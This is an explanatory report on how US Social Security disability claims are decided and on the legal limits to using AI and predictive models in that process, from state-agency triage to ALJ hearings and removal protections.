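# How far AI can go in deciding US Social Security disability claims

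## How a disability claim is decided

The Social Security Administration (SSA) is the US federal agency that pays pensions to retired workers and benefits to people too disabled to work. It decides more than two million disability claims a year. People whose claims it refuses can appeal to one of its administrative law judges (ALJs), who hear the case afresh and issue a written decision. SSA already uses software in this work, and its leaders want to use it more. How much more software can do depends on which questions a claim raises, who answers them and what evidence they use.

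### Two programs, one test

Congress created Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) in 1956. Workers pay for it through payroll tax, only people with a long enough work record qualify, and the benefit depends on past earnings. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), created in 1972, is funded by general tax revenue and goes to people in need, whatever their work history. More than eight million people rely on SSDI, according to *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Ortis, 2026), a letter from the head of the disability adjudication office at the Social Security Administration (SSA). People who apply to both programs at once account for about a quarter of the first decisions counted in SSA's *Representative Rates by Adjudicative Level* (2025). A successful claim is typically worth around $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus public health insurance through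 Medicare, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

For adults the two programs share one definition of disability. The Social Security Act defines it as the "inability to engage in any substantial gainful activity" because of a physical or mental impairment. Medical evidence must establish the impairment, and it must be likely to end in death or to last at least twelve months. "Substantial gainful activity" comes down to a dollar figure: in 2026, earnings of $1,690 a month or more, or $2,830 for blind people. SSA officials gave those amounts in slides for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026), a workshop held that April. Neither program pays for partial disability. (Children who claim SSI face a different test, which compares them with children of the same age who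 have no impairments. Everything below concerns adults.)

### The five steps

Every adult claim goes through the same questions in the same order, the five-step evaluation, and stops at the first step that settles it.

1. If the claimant is working and earning at the level of substantial gainful activity, the claim fails.
2. If the claimant has no severe impairment, or combination of impairments, that meets the twelve-month rule, the claim fails.
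3. If an impairment meets a listing (a published set of medical criteria) or equals one in severity, the claimant is disabled and nobody asks about work.
4. If the claimant can still do a job from their own recent past, the claim fails.
5. If the claimant could adjust to other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, the claim fails; if not, the claimant is disabled.

Before step four, the decision maker must determine the claimant's residual functional capacity (RFC), the most that person can still do in a full-time job despite the impairments. The last two steps depend on the RFC, and step five also depends on the claimant's age, education and work experience.

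At step two, SSA requires clinical signs or laboratory findings from a physician, a psychologist or another clinician on its approved list to establish that an impairment exists. A claimant's own account of pain is not enough, and neither is a diagnosis alone. Once the required evidence is in the file, SSA also considers everything else, including what the claimant reports. At step three, a claim can be approved but cannot be denied for failing to match a listing. A claimant whose condition does not fit the text of any listing can still succeed at this step by showing that it is just as severe as a listed one, which SSA calls medical equivalence.

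### One claim, from application to court

Carol Dunn, an invented claimant, is 54. She worked in a warehouse for twenty years, moving boxes that weighed up to 50 pounds. She hurt her back at 52, became depressed in the months that followed, stopped work and applied for SSDI.

An SSA field office first checks the non-medical requirements, chiefly whether Dunn has worked long enough. Her claim then goes to the state agency, a Disability Determination Services office (DDS), whose state employees follow SSA's rules and are funded by SSA. An examiner there requests records from the doctors she has named and decides from the file, without a hearing. Dunn has no earnings, so she passes step one. A scan of her spine and a psychologist's examination get her past step two. Her records match no listing. The examiner accepts that she cannot go back to lifting boxes, but concludes at step five that she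 could do lighter work and denies the claim. In a typical year, more than three-quarters of SSDI applicants are denied at this level, according to *Trump Administration Action Against Social Security Judges Threatens Fair Access to Benefits*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank.

Dunn asks for reconsideration, the second level. A different examiner at the state agency reviews essentially the same material and denies the claim again.

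The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ), who decides every question anew and is not bound by the earlier denials. Dunn, now 54, can add evidence and, for the first time since she applied, speak to the person who will decide her case. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, claimants usually wait more than two years between application and hearing, long enough for many conditions to get measurably worse. As a result, the judge often has more evidence than the examiner had, and the claimant's health has sometimes declined.

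If the judge also finds against her, Dunn can go to the Appeals Council, the last level of review inside SSA. The council can deny her request, dismiss it, issue a new decision or remand the case (send it back to a judge for further action), according to the Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council Requests for Review FY 2025*. After that she has 60 days to sue in federal district court. Chronicle Legal's *Federal Court Case Statistics* explains that the court reviews whether substantial evidence supports the ALJ's findings, rather than deciding for itself whether she is disabled. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the ALJ wrote and the evidence the ALJ cited for it.

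### Who does what at a hearing

Over 90 percent of hearings are now virtual, according to Ortis. The judge runs the hearing, questions the claimant and makes every finding. Dunn's representative, who would usually be a lawyer, gathers missing records and argues her case. Social Security Administration figures show that about 77 percent of claimants had a representative at the hearing level in fiscal 2025, compared with 29 percent at the first decision.

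The judge may also call experts. A medical expert gives an opinion on the records, for instance whether Dunn's back condition equals a listing. A vocational expert testifies about which jobs exist and what they demand. The judge typically describes a hypothetical person with Dunn's age, schooling, work history and limits, and asks whether that person could do Dunn's old job or any other. The answer is evidence, but the judge still has to decide whether the hypothetical person resembles Dunn.

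Afterwards, an SSA decision writer usually drafts the written decision from the judge's instructions, and the judge issues it. According to El Cronista, since October 2026 SSA has sent some claimants who win their full claim a short notice instead of the full set of decision documents, with the details in a worksheet in the electronic file.

Hearings change many outcomes. Judges approve about half of the SSDI cases that reach them, and those approvals make up roughly a quarter of all SSDI allowances, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In the year to July 2026, judges issued 355,317 decisions across both programs and allowed 57.6% of them, according to SSA files compiled by Chronicle Legal, though individual judges differ widely. A reversal does not always mean the state agency made an error, because by the hearing there is new evidence and time has passed. Still, a tool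 trained only on first decisions would learn from denials that judges with fuller files often reverse.

### The caseload

On 30 September 2026, the end of SSA's fiscal year, 911,000 first claims and about 358,000 hearings were pending, according to SSA updates and dashboard figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). The table compares these totals with the previous year's, which come from SSA's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*.

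| Level | Completed, fiscal 2025 | Pending, September 2025 | Pending, September 2026 | Average days, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 2,361,000 | 885,000 | 911,000 | 185 (September 2026) |
| Reconsideration | 605,000 | 370,000 | no figure | 241 (fiscal 2025) |
| ALJ hearing | 395,000 | 281,000 | 358,000 | 266 (October 2025 to April 2026) |

The hearing time comes from a table that the Social Security Administration prepared for Senator Susan Collins. Two years earlier, it was 357 days. The completed hearings include dismissals, so the number of decisions is lower.

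SSA presents all this as a success, and it partly is. Nearly 1.2 million initial claims were pending at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the agency's year-end release, cited in AMAC's *SSA Reports Shorter Wait Times, Smaller Disability Backlog in 2026* (2026), and people now wait about 40 days less for an answer. The backlog had fallen to 830,000 by early March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), but it has since grown by about 80,000. The queue for hearings grew by more than a quarter in a year. Some of that growth is probably the old backlog moving to the next stage, because state agencies that clear more claims also deny more, and denied claimants appeal. The backlog can also shrink because fewer people apply, not because the agency works faster. Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026), in *Social Security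 unraveling*, report falling numbers of claims and argue that changes at the agency have made benefits much harder to get.

Delay itself harms claimants. Nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on appeal, according to government auditors' figures that Glaze and colleagues cite.

Fewer judges are now available to shorten the queue. The Social Security Administration (SSA) had 1,121 in 2024. Its *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026) lists 990 on duty in October 2025 and 922 in July 2026, about 845 of whom were available for cases. From October 2025 to July 2026, roughly 2.4 new cases arrived per available judge per working day. A single file can exceed 1,000 pages. A judge given two such files in a day could not read both closely and also hold the hearings and decide the cases, which is why so much of the interest in software concerns finding information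 in medical records.

### Why SSA looks to software

SSA cut about 7,000 employees in 2025, mostly by paying people to leave. It had 49,683 staff in February 2026, down from 58,409 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). That was fewer than at the end of any fiscal year since 1967. The state agencies are shrinking too, from the equivalent of 13,424 full-time workers in fiscal 2024 to an expected 12,226 in 2026. Federal News Network reported in June 2026 that SSA had moved more than 2,000 of its remaining employees from claims and field offices to its telephone line.

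The Social Security Administration (SSA) nevertheless plans to decide more cases. Its fiscal 2027 budget request, in *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, sets a target of 534,000 completed hearings, 26% above the 2026 estimate. To meet that target, the hearings operation would have to complete 121 cases per year of staff time, up from 83 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, SSA expects its yearly spending on information technology, excluding pay for its own technical staff, to rise from about $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion.

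SSA Commissioner Frank Bisignano told a House committee in June 2026 that "you've got to use technology." According to Federal News Network, he credited technology improvements, including wider use of AI and automation, with saving the equivalent of 2,500 years of staff time. That figure covers the whole agency, including its telephone service, so it is weak evidence about disability decisions. Ortis writes that judges complete nearly 20 percent more cases a day than before, but does not separate the effect of software from that of virtual hearings or pressure on judges. In its statement for the June hearing, the staff union AFGE (2026) accused SSA of turning to AI and "automated adjudication" as substitutes for the people the public needs.

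### Decision support and automated decisions

The union's phrase covers two different uses of software. One is decision support, in which software sorts, searches, flags or drafts while a person makes the findings. For example, a program might list every page in Dunn's file where a doctor recorded how long she can sit, and the judge would read those pages and decide what they prove. A draft from a large language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can summarise records, answer questions and write) also counts as decision support, provided the judge has already made the findings it sets out.

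An automated decision is a finding or outcome that takes effect without a person having judged it, and it may cover only part of a claim. Lawyers would call the RFC a substantive finding, meaning a conclusion on a question that decides the case, whereas picking a hearing date is a clerical step. Suppose a program proposes that Dunn can stand for six hours a day, and the judge signs a decision denying her claim on that basis without weighing the proposal against her records and testimony. The finding that she can stand for six hours was automated, even though a judge signed the decision.

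## Who the law requires to make the decision

No provision of the Social Security Act expressly forbids software from deciding a disability claim. Congress addressed most of the Act's commands to the Commissioner, who does not personally decide two million claims. Narrower provisions involve other people, such as the doctor who should review the file and the judge who holds the hearing. Whether a program could lawfully find that Carol Dunn can stand for six hours a day depends on which stage her claim has reached, and on whether a person is involved at that stage because of a statute, an SSA regulation or only SSA practice.

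### The Commissioner, the state agency and the judge

Section 405(b) of title 42 of the US Code directs the Commissioner to make findings of fact and to decide each applicant's rights. A decision that goes even partly against a disability claimant must discuss the evidence and give the reasons for the outcome "in understandable language". A claimant who objects can have a hearing, and the Commissioner must then base the decision on the evidence produced there. For SSI, section 1383(c) imposes nearly the same duties. The statutory duty to explain does not cover fully favourable decisions, so the short notices that SSA now sends to some successful claimants do not breach it.

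The decision also has to rest on the reasons given. Suppose one model estimated how long Dunn can stand, and a second model then wrote a plausible explanation citing her spine scan. That explanation would not be the reason for the finding.

Section 405(l) lets the Commissioner delegate these powers to a "member, officer, or employee" of SSA. A program is none of these, which is probably the best textual argument against an automated decision. SSA could reply that its computers already calculate benefit amounts, and that nobody thinks the Commissioner has delegated powers to them because they are only instruments. That reply works for arithmetic, because an official chose the formula. It is much weaker for an RFC from a trained model, because no official has made the judgement.

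Section 421(a) assigns the first decision to a state agency, which is an institution rather than a person. Under section 421(h), before anyone makes an initial determination, the Commissioner must make "every reasonable effort" to ensure that a qualified physician has completed the medical part of the review, including any RFC. If the evidence indicates a mental impairment, the Commissioner must make the same effort to have a psychiatrist or psychologist complete it. Dunn has a bad back and depression, so both requirements apply to her.

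Under SSA's regulations, a medical or psychological consultant and a disability examiner normally make the state agency's determination together (20 C.F.R. 404.1615(c)). Section 404.1546 makes the consultant responsible for assessing the claimant's residual functional capacity at that stage, and the administrative law judge (ALJ) responsible for it at the hearing. Under sections 404.929 and 404.953, an ALJ conducts the hearing and issues a written decision with findings of fact and reasons.

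Section 405(b) does not mention ALJs. Section 423(h) of the same Act implies that they hold these hearings, because it provides interim benefits when an ALJ has found for a claimant and SSA takes too long to issue its final decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, would set a firmer requirement if it applies. When a statute requires an agency to decide cases on the record after a hearing, the APA generally allows only the agency itself, its members or an ALJ to preside. Whoever takes the evidence must also make the initial or recommended decision, unless that person becomes unavailable.

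Lawyers have argued for decades over whether the APA governs SSA hearings. The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) because SSA's procedure matched the APA's anyway. In 2020 SSA issued a rule letting administrative appeals judges, who sit on the Appeals Council and lack an ALJ's statutory protection, hold hearings too. *America's Disabled Workers Once Again in Crosshairs of Current Social Security Leadership*, from the ALJs' union, IFPTE, objects to this kind of move, in which SSA shifts cases from ALJs to "non-independent agency employees". Both sides in this dispute would still have a person decide the case.

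| Level | Required by statute | Added by SSA regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | State agency decides; SSA makes every reasonable effort to have a doctor or psychologist complete the medical review | Consultant and examiner normally decide together; consultant assesses RFC |
| Reconsideration | Little about who decides | State agency makes a new determination |
| Hearing | Hearing on request, decision on the evidence, reasons for any denial; an ALJ, if the APA applies | ALJ conducts the hearing, assesses RFC and issues a written decision |
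| Appeals Council | No such body required | Administrative appeals judges review the decision and assess RFC if they issue their own |
| Federal court | Federal judge reviews SSA's final decision | None |

### Approving claims without a doctor

SSA has removed a person from some first decisions before. In 1999 it launched the Single Decision Maker program, which let examiners process some claims without a consultant's signature. The Social Security Advisory Board (2015), a bipartisan body that advises the President, Congress and SSA, reported that twenty offices had used that authority for 16 years. Some of those examiners could deny claims alone as well as allow them. A 2010 SSA rule gave examiners in every state a narrower power to approve certain claims that SSA had identified as especially strong.

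In 2015, Congress extended section 421(h) to physical impairments and to approvals. Before this change, it applied only to denials, and only when the claimant showed signs of a mental impairment. All the authority described above for examiners to decide claims alone ended on 28 December 2018, according to instructions from the Social Security Administration (2024).

In January 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) again began letting some examiners approve claims without a medical consultant. Under Disability Examiner Decisional Authority (DEDA), a qualified examiner can approve an adult's initial claim based on physical impairments, signing both the medical evaluation and the residual functional capacity (RFC) form. SSA's *Temporary Instructions* cite a backlog of more than 1.12 million claims and a shortage of consultants as reasons for the change. To qualify, an examiner needs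 at least twelve months of deciding adult claims after training, a record of accurate medical assessments and a manager's endorsement.

An examiner cannot use this authority to deny a claim, to approve it from any date later than the earliest possible one, or to find medical equivalence. The authority also does not cover reconsiderations, children's claims or reviews of people already on benefits. Dunn's examiner could have approved her claim because of her back condition without the consultants, but needed them to deny it.

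Ortis, the head of SSA's disability adjudication office, says the scheme has expedited more than 150,000 cases since 2025. That is roughly 4 percent of first decisions over that period, assuming the fiscal 2025 pace of about 2.4 million a year. He gives no error rate, so the figure is evidence that examiners are using the power, but little evidence of whether they use it well.

SSA reconciles this with section 421(h) by relying on the word "effort". Congress required SSA to try to get a doctor's review, and SSA reads that as permission to proceed without one if it has tried. Each state agency must document what it did over the previous 18 months to recruit consultants: trying to raise pay to the going rate, advertising in at least two places, attending job fairs or mailing doctors, offering a flexible arrangement such as telework, and asking current consultants to approach their peers.

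That reading is defensible, but SSA applies it too broadly. The statute requires the effort "in any case" with the relevant evidence, which seems to mean an effort for each claimant, but SSA counts an office-wide recruitment drive. The instructions also let a state use DEDA even if its recruiting succeeded, on the assumption that spare consultants can help other states. An office with enough doctors could therefore still approve claims without them.

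If a claimant reports depression and the examiner can approve the claim on a back injury alone, the instructions tell the examiner to stop developing the evidence. But section 421(h) calls for an effort to involve a psychiatrist or psychologist whenever the evidence points to a mental impairment, with no exception for claims that succeed on other grounds.

The regulations fit no better. The provision that let examiners approve some claims alone expired in 2018, as the text reproduced by J. J. Keller shows. SSA has a separate regulation for testing new procedures, but the DEDA instructions cite the statute instead. Still, a lawsuit seems unlikely, because a claimant who has won in full has no reason to complain that no doctor was involved.

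SSA could introduce a future software scheme the same way, through an internal message and for approvals only, which would leave no losing party to take it to court. DEDA itself removes only the doctor. An experienced examiner still signs, adds "Disability Examiner Decisional Authority" to the determination form and can consult a doctor. If SSA also gave that examiner a proposed RFC from a model, the examiner would be the only person who could notice a mistake. The two-year authority expires on 16 January 2027, so SSA must soon decide whether to extend it.

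### The one who decides must hear

The constitutional cases start to matter at the hearing. The oldest is *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which traders at the Kansas City stockyards challenged maximum charges set by the Secretary of Agriculture. They said he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the traders had been denied the "full hearing" that Congress had promised.

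Hughes meant that the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. The Secretary did not have to sit in the hearing room. An examiner could take the evidence, and assistants could sift and analyse it.

Much of what software does for a judge looks like the sifting that *Morgan* allows. A program that finds every mention of standing or sitting in Dunn's 1,000 pages does an assistant's work, as long as the judge then weighs the passages. A judge who adopts a proposed RFC without weighing any evidence does what the traders accused the Secretary of doing. Many uses of software fall between these two, and their status is less clear. For example, if the program misses an important clinic note that contradicts the rest of the record, the judge may carefully weigh everything on the screen without ever considering that note.

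Dunn would struggle to prove any of this. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said the traders should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he reached his decision. Courts presume officials do their jobs, and they rarely let a losing party examine a judge's thinking. A log of which pages the judge opened would be different because it records actions rather than thoughts, and a claimant's lawyer would certainly ask for it.

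The Social Security Administration (SSA) lets one judge sign another's decision in one situation. *Administrative Law Judge Unavailable to Issue Decision* (Chief Judge Bulletin 25-01), which SSA issued in August 2025, covers judges who are away from work while their drafts await editing or signature. An absent judge can authorise the chief judge of the same hearing office to sign in their place, but only fully favourable decisions, dismissals and the orders that go with them. A dismissal ends a case without deciding whether the claimant is disabled, so the bulletin also covers some outcomes that do not favour the claimant.

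The absent judge must give the authorisation in writing, by official email or with a handwritten signature. SSA does not accept rubber stamps or other mechanical signatures. The chief judge should check that the draft follows the absent judge's instructions, can refuse to sign, and must click a box certifying that the authorisation exists. The chief judge may not have heard the case, but another judge has already decided it, so the bulletin does not support signing findings that no person made. The bulletin's retention date was 25 February 2026, so it may no longer be in force.

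Cases can also move to a new judge after the hearing. In July 2026 the Social Security Administration's *Prehearing Analysis and Case Workup* (2026) revised the part of the hearings manual on reassignment, which the bulletin had earlier superseded. A management judge can now reassign a case that another judge has already heard if a senior official agrees and the move avoids "a detriment to the public". The new judge then has to rely on testimony that someone else heard. A recording, or a transcript made by software, would help that judge satisfy *Morgan*. An automated summary of the testimony would be a much poorer substitute, because the software would already have filtered Dunn's answers by importance.

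### Evidence that nobody can question

Pedro Perales, a truck driver, said that a back injury had left him unable to work. SSA denied his claim, relying heavily on written reports from doctors who had examined him but did not testify. He objected that he could not cross-examine the doctors. In *Richardson v. Perales*, the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the reports could count as substantial evidence even though they were hearsay and testimony contradicted them.

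The law on evidence gives some support to using software. SSA hearings do not follow courtroom rules of evidence, so a document is not kept out of the file merely because a program wrote it. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court also declined to bar judges from relying on a vocational expert who would not hand over her private survey data.

But the Court trusted the reports in *Perales* for reasons that mostly do not apply to a language model. Independent doctors had written the reports, and nearly all had examined Perales in person. Their findings were broadly consistent. Perales could have asked to have the doctors summoned for questioning but did not. A language model has not examined Dunn. Her lawyer could perhaps summon an engineer who worked on the model, but the engineer could probably explain only how it was built and tested, not why it produced an answer of six hours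 instead of four.

The difficulty largely disappears if the judge uses the program's output only to find evidence. Suppose the program points to page 612, where Dunn's doctor wrote that she must lie down after an hour on her feet. The doctor's note is the evidence, and Dunn can contest it in the usual way. SSA has very little support in *Perales* if the judge treats the program's estimate of how long she can stand as evidence itself.

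### An automated denial under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The main test of whether a government procedure is fair enough comes from a disability case. SSA had stopped George Eldridge's benefits based on his file and offered a full hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld that procedure and told courts to weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

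Suppose a state agency let a program deny Dunn's first claim and nobody looked at her file. Her interest is substantial, given what a successful claim is worth. The Court gave Eldridge's interest somewhat less weight than a welfare recipient's because SSDI does not depend on need, so an SSI claimant would have a stronger case on this factor. Dunn is also an applicant, and the Supreme Court has not squarely held that applicants have the constitutional property interest in benefits that Eldridge had in keeping his. Lower courts have generally accepted that they can.

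The second factor would probably take up most of the argument. Eldridge cited how often SSA reversed itself on appeal, but the Court gave this little weight because claimants could keep adding evidence, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong. A claimant who cited ALJ reversal rates to challenge software would face the same objection. With software, however, SSA could measure errors better by giving the program and several experienced examiners the same closed files and comparing the results. If the examiners caught many of the program's wrong denials, that would be measurable evidence of the value of human review. The Court also said that the test is based on the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions. This is hard to apply to software because a single flaw in a program can affect every claimant with the same kind of record.

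On the third factor, SSA would point to its backlog and its shortage of doctors, both of which are real. But the extra safeguard in this example is having a person read the file before denying the claim. SSA already pays for that, so it could hardly call the burden unworkable.

My reading of these factors would be out of place in a brief for either side: an automated first denial might well survive *Eldridge*.

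The Court accepted a decision on paper in 1976 because a full hearing followed, and Dunn can still get a new decision from a judge. That reasoning gets weaker the longer she waits for the hearing. It also depends on her being able to answer the case against her. Eldridge had received a summary of the evidence and a chance to respond before his benefits stopped. If nobody at SSA could state the basis for a denial, Dunn would have nothing to answer. For first decisions, section 421 is a stronger obstacle to automation than the Constitution.

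An automated denial at the hearing level would be much harder to defend, because Dunn would have no right to a fresh decision at any later stage.

### Whether a judge can be fired

Requiring a judge to make the decision protects a claimant only if the judge is free to disagree with the agency. Before 1946, critics saw hearing officers as "mere tools of the agency concerned", a phrase quoted by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Congress responded in the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the statute quoted in JURIST's *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional* (2025), an agency can remove an administrative law judge only for "good cause established and determined by the Merit Systems Protection Board", which hears federal employment disputes. Congress also protected the board's own members from removal without cause.

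The protection has mattered at SSA before. New York University law professor Samuel Estreicher writes in *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that political officials tried to control SSA's decisions in the 1980s. Some federal courts resisted strongly, and SSA became an independent agency in 1995.

In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it considered the ALJs' protection unconstitutional. Its argument is that the President holds all executive power and so must be able to remove those who exercise it. Several rulings in 2026 have moved the law in that direction:

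- In March, Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) reported that the Merit Systems Protection Board had cleared the way for agencies to fire in-house judges without cause.
- A federal district court in Washington held in *VHS Acquisition Subsidiary No. 7 v. National Labor Relations Board* that the protections for the labour board's ALJs are unconstitutional. If higher courts agree, the ruling calls into question the tenure of every ALJ in the executive branch, according to CBIA's *Court Finds Administrative Law Judge Job Protections Unconstitutional* (2026).
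- On 29 June, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them.
- On 27 July, a federal judge in Texas held the protections for labour board members, their ALJs and members of the Merit Systems Protection Board unconstitutional, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *Slaughter Marked the End of Administrative Agencies' Independence* describes.

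None of these rulings concerns SSA's judges. The majority in *Slaughter* declined to settle "the fate of officials not before us". That case involved commissioners who head an agency, while ALJs are usually classed as "inferior officers", who work under a superior. The Court did not explicitly address the President's power over ALJs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), though the decision may have implications for them.

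SSA's judges have a better case than most officials for protection from removal. The Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026), which represents about 800 of them, argues in a court brief that they make no policy, follow detailed guidance and issue decisions that superiors can review and reverse. The President therefore keeps control of the outcome without threatening to fire them. The judges can also cite *Wiener v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court protected members of a commission that only decided compensation claims. *Slaughter* treated that case as narrow but did not expressly overrule it. Deciding who qualifies for a benefit is closer to that commission's work than to suing companies or writing rules for an industry.

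The next test is *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, which all the judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal employment cases, are due to hear on 10 December 2026 (Ricketts, *Quick Take*, 2026). The Justice Department fired the two immigration judges in the case without giving a reason. They are not ALJs and have different statutory protection, and the Association of Administrative Law Judges has asked the court not to assume that all agency judges are alike. A broad ruling against the immigration judges would still put SSA's judges at risk.

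Losing the protection would not necessarily invalidate the judges' decisions. The Texas judge severed the unconstitutional provisions and left the rest of the labour statute in place. In May, another Texas judge had refused to do that in a case about the same board, so the point is unsettled. If courts follow the July ruling, SSA hearings would go on as before, but the administration could dismiss the judges more easily.

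That would make a judge's review of software a weaker check. SSA already plans for each member of its hearings staff to complete many more cases, and a judge who regularly rejects a program's proposals, or reads the whole file to check them, will complete fewer. SSA already lawfully monitors judges with unusually high or low approval rates and checks a sample of approvals before they take effect. Good-cause protection lets a judge explain a slow pace to a board before losing the job. Without that protection, SSA would never need to order judges to accept the software's proposals, because they could infer that rejecting them often or reading whole files might put their jobs at risk.

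### What SSA could change without Congress

Only Congress can remove the claimant's right to a hearing, the duty to give reasons for a denial, the state agency's role or the duty to seek a doctor's review. The same is true of the administrative law judge's role at the hearing if the Administrative Procedure Act applies; otherwise, that role is less secure.

SSA could rewrite much of the rest through rulemaking, which normally means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and answering them. It could change who assesses the RFC, let examiners decide more claims alone or abolish the Appeals Council. It could also replace some individual judgements with general rules, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) that SSA can settle by regulation factual questions that do not vary between claimants. But if a regulation made a program's estimate binding on a question specific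 to the claimant, such as how long Dunn can stand, the judge would no longer be deciding that question on the evidence at the hearing, which would conflict with section 405(b). A regulation that required judges to consider the estimate but left them free to reject it would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

SSA can change manuals and bulletins even more easily, and it issued both DEDA and the signing bulletin without rulemaking. OMB Memorandum M-25-21 adds White House duties for high-impact AI, but a later administration can withdraw it. How much of the file a judge reads has even less protection. The regulations make the judge responsible for the RFC and require a decision based on the record, but they do not set a minimum time for reviewing the file or require the judge to open the pages behind a summary. SSA could give every judge a summarising tool and raise the number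 of cases it expects them to decide without amending any regulation.

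## Sorting claims and preparing the evidence with software

Software does much of its work on a disability claim before anyone makes a finding. When Carol Dunn applied, a model scored her application. Other programs may have fetched her hospital records, marked repeated pages and made the scans searchable. If she gets a hearing, software will transcribe it. The law on who must decide a claim hardly applies to these programs because none of them decides anything, but they do affect how long she waits and which pages the examiner or judge reads.

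### Picking out strong claims

The Social Security Administration (SSA) screens new applications through a process called Quick Disability Determinations (QDD). A predictive model scores each application form, because SSA has usually not collected the medical records yet. SSA moves a claim up the state agency's queue when approval looks highly likely and the medical evidence should be easy to get. According to an older SSA AI inventory, the scores are based on historical data from the application forms of millions of people, and SSA routinely refines the model to match recent applicants.

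An examiner still decides the claim. If the examiner cannot approve it in full, it returns to ordinary processing under SSA's regulations, so a false alarm wastes some of the examiner's time and does the claimant little harm. A miss is more serious because the claimant waits the usual six months or so for a first decision, and some of the people with the strongest claims are dying. Hardly anyone could notice a miss, since the claimant has no score to question and the examiner who opens the file months later sees a strong claim that arrived in the usual way. SSA could look for misses by pulling old approvals that needed very little evidence and checking why the model had not flagged them.

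One weakness is that the model depends on how applicants describe their condition on the form. An applicant who writes "stage IV pancreatic cancer" gives it much more information than one who writes "stomach trouble, very tired", although both may have the same disease. Most applicants have no representative at this stage to help them with the wording. The flag may also make the model look more accurate when it hasn't improved. If examiners can see the flag, they may be slightly more willing to approve the claim, and SSA then uses their approvals as historical data to refine the model.

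Compassionate Allowances, which SSA started in 2008, uses a list of diagnoses instead of a score. The list reached 300 conditions in August 2025 and includes pancreatic cancer and the nerve disease ALS. Under SSA's regulations, these impairments invariably qualify under the listings on minimal but sufficient medical evidence. Software compares the conditions on the application with the list and flags any match. The examiner then needs a record that confirms the diagnosis, such as a biopsy report.

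This is closer to word matching than to prediction, and SSA's older inventory does not list it among the agency's AI uses. It fails when an applicant misspells the disease, or reports symptoms because no doctor has named the disease yet. An examiner who recognises the condition can add the flag by hand, but only after opening the file.

Both flags once affected who decided a claim as well as when. The 2010 rule that let examiners approve some claims without a doctor applied to claims in these two programs, so for eight years a model's score could determine whether a doctor had to review a claim. DEDA, the current scheme that lets examiners approve claims alone, does not depend on a flag. But when an examiner uses it on a flagged claim, the computer-generated flag suggests that approval is likely, and no doctor has to agree.

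Another model in the older inventory slows some claims down. It flags online applications that look high-risk, and SSA staff review those before anyone considers whether the applicant is disabled. An honest applicant whose claim is flagged will notice the delay but probably won't know the reason.

### Reordering appeals

SSA's appellate staff built a model to estimate which cases waiting at the hearing level would end in an award. As Glaze and colleagues describe it, the model used only case data from SSA's electronic systems, with no medical records. It was a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. Such a model starts from the overall odds of an award and multiplies them by one ratio for each characteristic of the case:

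odds of an award = overall odds × ratio for characteristic 1 × ratio for characteristic 2 × …

Each ratio compares how common the characteristic is among awards with how common it is among other cases. Suppose 3 percent of cases end in an award, so the odds are 3 to 97. If being over 55 and having a history of heavy work are each twice as common among awards as among other cases, the model doubles the odds twice. The odds become 12 to 97, a probability of about 11 percent.

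The method is "naive" because it treats the characteristics as unrelated. If nearly all the older claimants in the data also did heavy work, the second doubling counts the same evidence twice, and the true chance is closer to 6 percent.

Double counting may explain the model's main fault, which was flagging too many cases as likely allowances. It flagged about 10 percent of cases, while the average "fully favorable rate" was 2.5 to 3 percent. Glaze and colleagues do not specify which cases that average covers, but it cannot cover all hearing decisions, because judges allow more than half of those. If it covers the cases the model scored, at least seven in ten of the flagged cases were not allowances.

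That record would be terrible for a program that awarded benefits, but it is tolerable for one that only reorders a queue, and SSA officials found the model useful for moving likely allowances forward. Even three real allowances in every ten flagged cases would be about ten times the rate in the queue as a whole. The other claimants wait slightly longer. In a queue of 100 cases, moving ten from random positions to the front moves those ten up 45 places each and the other ninety back 5 places each, on average. A claimant with a strong case that the model missed is among the ninety and has no way of finding out.

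SSA sensibly hid the scores from adjudicators so that predictions would not influence decisions, but an adjudicator who notices that strong cases tend to arrive first can still guess which cases scored well. The prediction is easier to infer with PATH, a model in the older inventory. PATH identifies cases likely to succeed at the hearing level, and SSA refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for priority review, so the reviewer can infer the prediction from the referral. If that leads the reviewer to approve a doubtful case, the claimant will not appeal, so only SSA's own checks on approvals could catch any mistake.

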